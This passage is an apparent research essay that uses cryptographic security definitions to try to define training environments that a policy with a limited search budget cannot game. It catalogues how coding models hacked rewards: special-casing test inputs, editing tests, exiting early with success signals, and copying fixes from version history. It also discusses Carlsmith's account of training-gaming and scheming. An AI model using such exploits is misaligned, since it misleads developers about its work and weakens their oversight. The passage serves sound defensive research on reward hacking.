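# Defining when a training environment cannot be gamed by a policy of limited search power

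## Training environments, exploits and the idea of a limited attacker

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach programming, mathematics and, increasingly, office work. If the scoring procedure has a flaw, the model can collect reward by exploiting it without completing the task, and training will reinforce that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming.

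A training environment with no flaws could not be gamed, but it is hard to see how anyone would build one for work as open-ended as repairing software. Cryptography uses a weaker standard. Cryptographers call an encrypted message secure even though anyone who guesses the key can read it, because no attacker can make enough guesses. By analogy, one could require only that no model within a stated search budget can find a flaw to exploit for reward. There appears to be no established definition of this kind for training environments. The ideas it needs come from two literatures, one on how graded environments fail and the other on how to define security against an attacker with limited resources.

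### Tasks, graders and exploits

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training material. They describe a cycle in which the model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents, and then makes an attempt. A grader, usually a program but sometimes another language model with a scoring guide, scores the attempt. The training software then uses the scores to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies come up more often.

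Usage varies, and the line between "environment" and "task" is fuzzy. Here a *training environment* means a set of tasks, the interface through which the model acts on them, and the *grader* that turns the result into reward. Some papers call the grader a verifier. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The *intended outcome* is what the designers wanted done. It has no direct influence on training, because training updates the weights using only the grader's score.

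In a small example coding task, a software library contains a function that should return the median of a list of numbers but returns the wrong number for lists of even length. The policy receives the library and a bug report, and it may read and edit the files. When it stops, the grader runs a test file that calls the function on four lists and compares the results with the right answers. The reward is 1 if all four match and 0 otherwise. The designers want the function to be right for every list.

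Suppose now that the policy finds the test file and writes a function that recognises those four lists and returns the stored answers. The fault remains for every other list of even length, but the reward is 1, as it would be for a genuine repair. This is an *exploit*, a way of acting that earns the reward without the intended outcome. NIST, the American standards institute, similarly describes reward hacking as convergence on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Some formal definitions are stricter. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a stand-in reward ungameable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward.

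Real coding environments resemble the median task on a larger scale. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), builders usually collect pairs of bug reports and fixes from public code repositories, reset each repository to its state before the fix, and reward the policy for passing tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Recorded exploits include editing or deleting the tests, special-casing the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success signal.

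Resetting a repository can also leave the later fix in its version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models exploited this. On one task, the model used an ordinary version-control command to display the published fix and changed the function to match. On another, it copied the missing code from a leftover build directory. The developers then removed the revealing history, the build files and the duplicate copies of the source, and isolated the test files from the model's edits.

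Definitions differ on whether a copied fix is an exploit, given that the repaired program works. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of a model of that name, counts it as one because the patch passes the tests without showing that the model derived the repair from the bug report and the code it was given. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) defines an exploit more narrowly, as a patch that passes the tests but *behaves differently* from the known correct patch, so a copy of the correct patch is not an exploit. The definitions differ in whether the intended outcome is only a working program or also includes the policy repairing it by its own reasoning. "Exploit" has no definite meaning in an environment until its designers decide which outcome they want.

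Even on the narrow definition, exploits have ended up in training data. Rajan examined a public collection of coding attempts that other researchers had kept because they passed their tests, and had then used to train a model. He ran 873 of these attempts alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer on cases described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless changes in ordering or formatting. A review by a language model put the share of plainly wrong fixes at 6.9%, and other model reviews put it between 6.4% and 10.5%. The exact figure is uncertain because no person labelled the cases, but one of the wrong patches treated the test's exact input as a special case, as the cheat in the median example does.

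An environment can also contain an exploit that never affects training, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the policy produces. Barber and Denain explain that common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and shift the model towards the better ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Their interviewees therefore want tasks that the model already solves occasionally, for instance once in 64 or 128 attempts. Likewise, if a policy finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will contain it with a probability of about 0.6%, but it should appear about ten times over 100,000 attempts. If an honest solution is rarer still, each appearance of the exploit stands out as a success, and the update makes the exploit more likely to recur.

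EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that an environment can contain exploits that models do not readily discover. EleutherAI deliberately built 26 types of exploit into about 750 coding problems, then found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Its researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise reward hacking from one problem to another. Builders of commercial environments still take the danger seriously. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the preceding year.

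### Why exploits matter for scheming

A model that cheats on coding tasks is a poor programmer, but the more serious worry is what else training selects for when cheating is rewarded. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term *training-gaming* for when a model understands the process that trains it and aims its behaviour at some part of the reward process, whatever the designers intended. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good products. Some training-gamers might simply value the reward. A *schemer* games training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It scores well now because a low score could lead the developers' training process to change its goals.

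Suppose two equally skilled policies can each do a fraction *s* of the tasks properly. The aligned policy does what the designers intended and does not use exploits, even when it notices them. The training-gaming policy does the same work where it can. On the tasks it cannot do, it looks for an exploit and finds one in a fraction *h* of cases. If each accepted task gives a reward of 1, the average reward is *s* for the aligned policy and *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* for the training-gaming policy. With *s* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.1, the averages are 0.60 and 0.64. The advantage could be larger, because an exploit may also be quicker or more reliable than honest work on tasks the policy could have done properly.

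Training changes one policy in many small steps rather than choosing between two finished policies. Carlsmith regards this as a serious objection to some accounts of how schemers might arise. On this objection, if only the complete schemer earns more reward, and no partial change towards it does, small steps may never lead there. Exploits weaken the objection somewhat, because a little more attention to the grader can uncover one more exploit and raise reward immediately, without any long-term plan. This directly favours training-gaming, whether the model's goal is reward or power. The damage may also extend beyond gaming. Rajan cites earlier work in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalised to broader misalignment.

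If *h* is zero, both policies earn *s*. This is a *reward tie*, in which a training-gaming policy earns no more than one that does what the designers intended. It may well earn less, because a schemer has to spend effort reasoning about its long-term goal, how reward serves that goal and whether a chance to defect has come. The aligned policy can spend that effort on the task.

When an aligned policy ties with others on reward, factors besides reward determine which one training selects. Carlsmith calls these factors "extra criteria". They correspond to what machine learning researchers call inductive biases, which make a learning process settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. One argument for expecting schemers is that they may be the most numerous kind of high-scoring model. Very many long-term goals, from making paperclips to spreading happiness,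 would give a model a reason to score well in training, whereas few goals lead a model to do the intended task for its own sake.

Carlsmith does not accept this *counting argument* in its strict form. Training need not choose at random among high-scoring models, just as people can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. In his toy calculation, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could halve the set of candidates, 100 additional steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But training can favor one model over another only if they differ in a way that affects training, and when their rewards are exactly equal, the difference has to come from something other than reward. It could come from the schemer's extra reasoning, which Carlsmith guesses is a larger disadvantage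 than any advantage of having a simpler goal. It could also come from early training, which may have given the model goals close to the intended ones before it understood enough about its situation to scheme.

He keeps a vaguer version of the counting argument and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained by standard methods. He says the number comes from intuition, not from a model of the considerations. An ungameable environment would remove one of the pressures behind that estimate without settling the rest of the dispute. It would also not reveal whether training had produced a schemer or an aligned model, since the two may behave alike throughout training if they earn equal reward.

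### The attack game

How useful a tie is depends on how anyone could know that *h* is zero, and Rajan's audit shows why this is hard to know. He had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, search for exploits in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. It found exploits in 11 of them, or 22.4%. Given the same instructions and tasks, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits in 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs. Rajan concludes that the rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and that auditors should report it with the attacker's name.

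Cryptographers have long included the attacker in their definitions of security. An attacker with unlimited time could break nearly every cipher in practical use by trying all the keys, so cryptographers ask how well an attacker with given resources can do in an *attack game*. The challenger plays the honest user of the system, and the adversary can be any algorithm within the stated limits. The rules fix what the adversary may see, what it may ask for, and what counts as winning. *Provable Security & Computational Cryptography* (Kobeissi, 2025) introduces the idea with a version in which the victim draws a secret key at random, the adversary chooses a message, the victim encrypts it, and the adversary sees the result, called the ciphertext. An adversary that can have messages encrypted this way has access to an *encryption oracle*.

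Many security properties take the form of a game with two experiments, a pattern that Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, set out in general terms. The adversary follows the same procedure in both, and only the challenger behaves differently. For encryption, the adversary hands over two messages of equal length. In Experiment 0 the challenger encrypts the first message, and in Experiment 1 the second. The adversary studies the ciphertext and outputs a single bit, 0 or 1. Write W₀ for the event that it outputs 1 in Experiment 0, and W₁ for the event that it outputs 1 in Experiment 1. Its *advantage* is then

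|Pr[W₀] − Pr[W₁]|.

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext outputs 1 equally often in both experiments, so its advantage is 0, while one that always recognises the right message has advantage 1. In general, advantage measures how much better an attacker does than the best result the definition permits. If the adversary must guess a hidden coin toss, the permitted success rate is one half, and only the excess over that counts.

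The course text *Formal Models for Cryptography* describes a simple attack in this game. The adversary knows that a ciphertext contains either "Yes" or "No", and it has an encryption oracle. The encryption is deterministic, so the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The adversary asks the oracle to encrypt "Yes". If the result matches the original ciphertext, the message was "Yes", and otherwise it was "No". The adversary wins every time with one request and without learning anything about the key, so a longer key would not help. The usual remedy is to mix fresh random bits into every encryption, so that two encryptions of "Yes" look different.

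### Two ways of stating the limit

There are two standard ways to say how limited the attacker is. The first, *asymptotic security*, describes a family of systems indexed by a number *n*, usually the key length. The system is secure if every attacker that runs in *polynomial time* has a *negligible* advantage. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Negligible means that the advantage eventually falls below the inverse of every fixed power of *n*, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. The two notions fit together well because an attacker who repeats an attack with negligible success a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance overall.

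Asymptotic definitions make for elegant theorems, but they don't establish what happens at any particular size. An attack that takes 2 to the power *n*/10 steps does not run in polynomial time, so an asymptotic definition excludes it. At *n* = 128, however, the attack takes about 7,000 steps, which a laptop completes in an instant.

*Concrete security* uses numbers instead of growth rates. A system is secure at the level (*t*, *q*, ε) if every attacker that computes for at most time *t* and makes at most *q* attempts succeeds with probability at most ε. (In games where blind guessing already wins half the time, ε bounds the advantage over guessing instead.) Time and attempts have separate limits because attackers can do some work in private but need responses from the system for the rest. For example, an attacker forging an authentication tag, a short code that proves a message genuine, needs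 those responses if it can only submit guesses and see whether the system accepts them. With a tag of 128 random bits and 2⁴⁰ guesses, about a trillion, *Provable security notes / II* bounds the chance of a forgery at 2⁻⁸⁸. A training environment has a fixed size and a finite number of graded attempts, so the concrete form is a natural model for defining ungameability with a search budget.

The power of a small secret shows in a single calculation. Suppose an attacker has one message together with its ciphertext under a 128-bit key, so that it can recognise the right key when it tries it. The attacker tests 10¹⁸ keys every second and keeps going for 10⁹ seconds, which is almost 32 years. That makes 10²⁷ guesses. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The probability of success is therefore

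10²⁷ / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

about 3 in a million million. To reach an even chance, the same attacker would need more than five trillion years. An attacker a million times faster would still succeed within 32 years only about 3 times in a million, and a user who worried about such an attacker could restore the original odds by adding 20 bits to the key.

### Hardness assumptions and reductions

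The calculation assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use. It is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved but tested claim that no attacker within a given budget can solve a certain kind of problem. The tests are public attempts to solve the problem, often over decades, by people with strong incentives to succeed. Such an assumption can turn out to be false, in which case anything that depends on it fails too.

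Cryptographers try to make many systems rest on few assumptions. They do this with *reductions*, proofs that any successful attack on a system would yield a solution to a problem believed to be hard. One example uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string of bits. The assumption is that no attacker with a given amount of time can tell this string from truly random bits, except with some tiny advantage. To encrypt a message, the user flips each bit where the generator's string has a 1 and leaves the other bits unchanged. Each key encrypts only one message.

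Suppose an algorithm A breaks this encryption by distinguishing encryptions of two messages of its choice with advantage ε. One can then build an algorithm B that attacks the generator.

1. B receives a long string and has to decide whether it came from the generator or is truly random.
2. B lets A choose its two messages, picks one of them by a coin toss, and encrypts it with the string.
3. B passes the ciphertext to A, and A says which message it thinks it has seen.
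4. If A is right, B answers "generator". If A is wrong, B answers "random".

When the string is truly random, the ciphertext is random whichever message was encrypted, so A is right with probability exactly ½. When the string comes from the generator, A receives a real ciphertext and is right with probability ½ + ε/2. The probability that B answers "generator" is therefore ε/2 higher in the second case, and B takes only slightly more time than A. If no algorithm with that much time can attack the generator with an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰, then none with slightly less time can attack the encryption with an advantage above 2⁻⁷⁹.

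The argument covers every algorithm within the time limit, including those that nobody has thought of and those that a much cleverer attacker might devise, so it doesn't need to list possible attacks on the encryption and check them one by one. But it covers only the system as the game describes it. In their preface, Boneh and Shoup warn that one error of specification or programming can leave the most secure system completely insecure, and that no amount of unit testing will uncover a vulnerability in a cryptosystem. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of software gives the expected results, and many coding environments use them as the grader.

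### A weak defender

In the 128-bit example, the defender is far weaker than the attacker. An ordinary phone encrypts the message in a fraction of a second, yet a machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second cannot recover it in a lifetime. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the cipher and is the better mathematician. The message is safe because the defender drew a secret key at random and the cipher poses a problem that is hard for anyone without that key. Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's.

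People who build training environments would like to know that a policy of limited search power cannot game them, because the policy can easily search more than they can. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that makes environments, that developers spend around $2,400 on computation per task during training. Most of that computation presumably goes into honest attempts, but the policy may find an exploit at any point. The policy may also become more capable than the people and models that checked the environment beforehand.

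The designers of the median task could give it a kind of secret by keeping the four test lists out of the policy's reach or drawing new ones at random for every attempt. A function that only recognises four particular lists would then earn nothing. But a policy could still end the program early with a signal of success, because that requires no knowledge of the lists. Could an environment as a whole rely on both a secret and a hard problem, so that designers with modest resources could stop a far stronger policy from gaming it?

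## Ungameability relative to a set of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), whose paper also circulates under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It puts no limit on how hard a policy searches. It starts instead from a set of policies and two reward functions. The *proxy* reward is the one that training uses, which in a training environment is the grader's score. The *true* reward is a number that measures how well the policy achieved the intended outcome. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under each. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to the set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

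J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are *unhackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

The definition does not depend on whether training would move from π to π′. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left this out because nobody can reliably predict which policies reinforcement learning will pass through. They cite an experiment with a simulated running robot, in which better optimisation suddenly produced a cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

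The main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, written [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designers forget the kitchen and use the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair of rewards is unhackable. Each extra point of proxy reward means one more clean room out of the attic and bedroom, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true reward never falls. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2, which reverses the ranking.

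Small changes in what the designers want can have the same effect. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the count ranks it lower.

An unhackable proxy can still have exploits in the sense used here. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot that never enters the kitchen earns full reward without the intended outcome. The definition allows this because a robot that cleans all three rooms earns the same proxy reward, and a tie is not a reversal. Whether rewards are unhackable also depends on the set of policies, as the median task from the previous section shows. A policy that repairs the function properly and a policy that stores the four test answers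 both get a proxy reward of 1, but their true rewards are 1 and 0. If the set contains only these two policies, the rewards are unhackable. Adding an honest policy that succeeds 60% of the time makes them hackable. It earns 0.6 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the cheating policy above it and the true reward ranks the cheating policy below it. A model in training usually succeeds only some of the time, so any realistic set includes policies of this kind.

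### Why large policy sets contain a reversal

The proxy [1, 1, 0] was unhackable because the robot either cleaned a room or did not. Suppose it can also decide at random whether to clean a room. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable with these policies allowed.

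Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses *visit counts*. For each state *s* and action *a*, the visit count F(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by its visit count:

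J(π) = Σ R(*s*, *a*) F(*s*, *a*).

So reward is linear in visit counts. If one treats the rewards R and the visit counts F as vectors, J is their dot product R · F, and the difference in reward between two policies is R · *d*, where *d* is the difference between their visit counts. A reversal needs a *d* for which R_proxy · *d* is positive and R_true · *d* is negative. One choice always works when the two reward vectors point in different directions. Scale both vectors to length 1 and subtract the true one from the proxy. If θ is the angle between them, then

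R_proxy · *d* = |R_proxy| (1 − cos θ) and R_true · *d* = −|R_true| (1 − cos θ).

The signs are opposite unless θ is zero, and they stay opposite however small one makes *d*. Hence a policy set contains a reversal if it includes some policy together with everything close to it, because a small step in the direction *d* then leads to another policy in the set. (Visit counts cannot vary freely, since a robot has to enter a room before it can clean it, so the argument uses only the part of each reward vector that lies along possible changes.)

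A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes all the near neighbours of some policy. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same score, they are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. An unhackable proxy must therefore either reproduce the designers' whole ranking of policies or provide no training signal.

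The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well, because the set of policies within some small distance of the best proxy reward also contains an open subset. It applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the definition to language models trained with a method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The expected reward there is the sum of each response's probability multiplied by its reward, so it is linear too. It is less clear whether Theorem 1 covers a particular language model. There are vastly more possible conversations than weights, so adjusting the weights cannot change every action probability independently, and the policies that the model can represent may not contain an open subset. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set without an open subset that allows an unhackable proxy,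 and another on which the same proxy fails.

### Finite sets and a missing condition

The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. By Theorem 2, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that does not score all policies equally and is not equivalent to the true reward. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until some pair of policies is about to swap order, and stopping when their scores are equal. The proxy then ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it does not reverse the order of any pair.

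*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this theorem. The original proof assumes, without stating it, that the visit counts of the policies do not all lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample is a set of two policies. A proxy that ranks them in the right order is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks them in the wrong order is hackable, and one that scores them equally gives every policy the same score, so the proxy that the theorem promises cannot exist. The theorem also fails for any number of policies that differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic. The later paper treats the gap as a minor oversight, and the condition is easy to satisfy in practice.

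Because a computer stores weights with limited precision, any given model can represent only finitely many policies, so the theorem technically applies. But its proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward and the ranking of every policy in the set, and designers who had both would hardly need a proxy. A coarser grader, such as a pass-or-fail test that ties enormous numbers of policies at once, is not safe merely because it draws fewer distinctions. Skalse and colleagues studied a toy environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For each ranking that a reward function could produce, a simplified reward could tie only two of the six pairs of policies, and tying three policies always tied all four.

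### Allowing small reversals

A reversal may hardly matter if the amounts are tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a tolerance for small reversals, though for a different source of error, the *world model*, which is a simulation of how an environment responds to actions. A policy trained in an imperfect copy of an office program, for instance, may learn something that works only in the copy. A world model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies one way and the real environment ranks them the other way. The proof by visit counts no longer works, because reward is not linear in the probabilities that describe the environment's responses. The paper compares slopes instead. If some small change to the policy raises reward in the simulation and lowers it in reality, there is a reversal, and if no such change exists, the two rank every policy alike. The conclusion for sets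 with an open subset is the same as for rewards, but the hopeful result for finite sets has no counterpart for world models.

The relaxed version counts a reversal only if both sides disagree by more than ε. A pair of policies makes the world model *ε-exploitable* if the simulation favours one of them by more than ε and reality favours the other by more than ε. The paper then derives a *safe horizon*, the longest task for which no reversal of that size can occur. Let δ be the largest error in the simulation's probabilities for a single step, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is

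H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a one-step error of 1% and ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, H is an effective horizon of 11 steps. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead future rewards still matter. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends H only to 101 steps. Long tasks need very accurate simulations because errors accumulate over a task.

The last part of the proof also applies to graders. Suppose the proxy and true rewards of each policy in the set differ by at most B. A reversal larger than ε on both sides requires the errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. They can add up to at most 2B, so no reversal can be larger than B on both sides. This is useful when a grader is slightly wrong about everything. In the median task, though, the policy that stores the test answers has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. That one policy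 raises B to 1, its largest possible value, so the guarantee rules nothing out, however unlikely anyone is to find the policy.

### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy reward by imagining typical behaviour and picking something that tracks their goal there, rather than by considering every possible policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this practice. It starts with a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and requires the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

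In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to manage traffic. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400.

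The threshold makes this definition more lenient than one that counts exploits. Suppose a base policy properly repairs 50% of its programs, and after training it properly repairs 70% and cheats successfully on another 10%. One in eight of its rewards now comes from an exploit, but its true reward has risen, so no reward hacking has occurred under this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much damage optimisation can do. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. Then

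true gain ≥ (1/*r*) [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of new to old frequency for each action in each state, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. The authors used this as a training penalty in five environments, and with well-chosen settings the policies beat the base policy on true reward. In the traffic simulation, the best result was about −1,150.

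A high correlation proves little about rare exploits. For example, a base policy might solve half of its tasks honestly, find an exploit by chance once in a million attempts, and otherwise fail. The grader's score agrees with the true reward in all but one attempt in a million, so the correlation is about 0.999998. If training then produces a policy that always uses the exploit, the proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of one standard deviation. The new policy's χ² is about a million, which makes the square root in the bound about 2. The bound therefore allows the true reward to fall by one standard deviation, from 0.5 to 0, and it does fall that far. The high correlation reflects the grader's accuracy on ordinary attempts, which the new policy no longer makes.

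A good base policy is not always available. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use a mediocre reference policy instead. They train a policy on the proxy reward, ask people to compare its attempts with the reference policy's, learn a correction to the reward from the answers, and repeat. This method finds flaws that the trained policy has already exploited, so it repairs an environment step by step but does not certify it in advance.

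### Limiting selection

The χ² penalty limits how far optimisation can move within the policy set without changing the set itself. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, an older proposal, does this with a simpler guarantee (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). It takes a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. For example, if the distribution is of actions a human might take and *q* = 0.1, it picks from the tenth with the highest proxy reward.

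Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the base distribution gives an action probability D, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D/*q*. So if actions' hidden costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. However, it requires that the proxy's hidden errors never undervalue actions, and no finite bound holds for a method that may take actions outside the base distribution.

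Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three, because the reinforcement learners gamed the flawed rewards. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

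*Best-of-n sampling* is a close relative that is easier to apply to a language model. The model makes *n* independent attempts, the grader scores them, and the best one is kept. An exploit can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* attempts. If each attempt contains an exploit with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*.

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *n* = 1,000, this is at most 10⁻³, regardless of how highly the grader scores the exploit or how bad its outcome would be. So *n* measures how strongly the grader's errors can influence the result. No action becomes more than *n* times as likely as before, which also keeps χ² below *n*. In the one-in-a-million example above, the square root in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would fall from about 2 to about 0.06.

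One can turn this into a policy set by including only policies that make no action more than 1,000 times as likely as the base policy does. Every policy in the set then uses the exploit at most once in 1,000 attempts. But if the base policy gives every action some probability, the set includes every policy sufficiently close to the base policy, so it contains an open subset. By Theorem 1, the proxy is therefore hackable on this set, even though the exploit can have very little effect there.

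### When sampling becomes search

The bound holds only while attempts come from the distribution used to measure *p*, and reinforcement learning changes that distribution after every batch. Suppose each round of training only samples two attempts and trains the model to imitate the better one. If the exploit always wins, its probability roughly doubles each round while it is still rare. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, enough to make a one-in-a-million exploit common. This calculation ignores the chance that the exploit never appears among the sampled attempts, but it shows that a bound computed with *n* = 2 for a single round does not cover the whole of training.

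Long tasks weaken the guarantee even without training. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple example suggests one reason. Suppose an exploit takes six steps, and the base policy has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. It completes the exploit once in a million attempts on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses among whole attempts completes it at most once in 100,000. If the quantilizer chooses separately at each step, the upper bound on its chance of getting that step right is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so it could complete the exploit every time.

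A policy that searches deliberately can also learn from its attempts. In the same example, suppose the environment shows after each step whether the choice was right, perhaps through an error message, and lets the policy try again. The policy then needs at most 60 tries in total, ten for each step, whereas blind attempts would take about a million on average. The probability of one in a million is still correct for a policy that is not looking for the exploit, but it does not apply to one that is. The gap between the two attackers in Rajan's audit also suggests this. A policy whose weights already contain the exploit does not need to search at all.

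Measuring *p* for the base policy is therefore not enough, and a policy set doesn't include such a probability anyway. Suppose a grader has a forgotten test mode that gives full reward to any attempt that prints a certain random 128-bit string, which the policy cannot read. One possible policy always prints that string. If a set contains it and an honest policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the environment is hackable relative to that set, just like the median task with its test file in plain view. Yet a policy that guesses blindly has no better chance of finding the string than of guessing a 128-bit key.

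Skalse and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that future work measure hackability in proportion to the probability that optimisation encounters the policies involved. That probability depends on how the policy searches, how much computation it uses and how many graded attempts it makes, but a policy set specifies only which policies exist.

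## Ungameability relative to a search budget

A definition with a search budget limits how much a policy may compute and how many graded attempts it may make. Nobody appears to have published one for training environments, but existing definitions in cryptography, game theory and software security suggest three versions. The *search form* limits the chance of finding an exploit. The *reward form* limits the extra reward a policy can gain from exploits. The *simulation form* requires that honest work could have earned the same rewards with little extra effort.

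All three use the same attack game. The attacker is a *searcher*, which can be any algorithm, including a training run together with the policy it produces.

1. The designers publish a procedure for generating environments.
2. An opponent who has studied the procedure chooses a searcher.
3. The designers run the procedure to draw an environment at random, including any secrets such as hidden test cases.
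4. The searcher attempts tasks. It may use at most *t* units of computation and at most *q* *graded episodes*, meaning complete attempts for which it learns the reward.

The opponent must choose the searcher before the environment is drawn. Otherwise, it could choose one that already contains an exploit for that environment. Any single fixed environment has the same problem. The searcher may still know a great deal about how such environments tend to fail, and this prior information counts as part of its search budget, along with *t* and *q*.

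### The search form

An environment is ungameable in the search form at the level (*t*, *q*, ε) if, for every searcher within the budget,

Pr[some graded episode earns full reward without the intended outcome] ≤ ε.

This definition takes concrete security from cryptography and replaces the forged message with an exploit. In the environment with the forgotten test mode, a searcher that cannot read the 128-bit string finds it with probability at most *q*/2¹²⁸. If the environment has no other flaw, it is ungameable for any realistic *q*.

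The event inside the brackets needs a test that separates exploits from intended outcomes. In cryptography, the challenger can usually check whether the attacker has won. Training environments have no easy check of this kind, or their designers would have used it as the grader. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the problem by wrapping an existing environment and adding files that contain known opportunities to cheat. A program can then determine with certainty whether a policy took one. This measures how readily policies use known flaws, but it cannot bound the chance that they find an unknown one.

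*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured search success directly on a small scale. Its searcher submitted answers from a fixed pool to graders with deliberate bugs. It found an exploit within two graded answers in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics tasks and 98 of 100 on tasks that call software tools, and within four answers in every trial. It found no exploits against strict graders. Because the definition covers every searcher within the budget, this one's success is enough to show that ε must be large for the buggy graders. Its failure against the strict graders is much weaker evidence that they can't be gamed, since a searcher that isn't limited to the pool might find an exploit.

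The search form also misses exploits that earn partial credit, such as 0.99 out of 1, because it counts only those that earn full reward. Designers who give partial credit would have to set a lower threshold.

### The reward form

The reward form compares the searcher with honest competitors. Call a policy *intended* if it collects reward only by producing the intended outcome, and let B(*t*, *q*) be the highest average reward that an intended policy can reach with the same budget. An environment is ungameable in the reward form if the policy that any searcher produces earns, on average, at most

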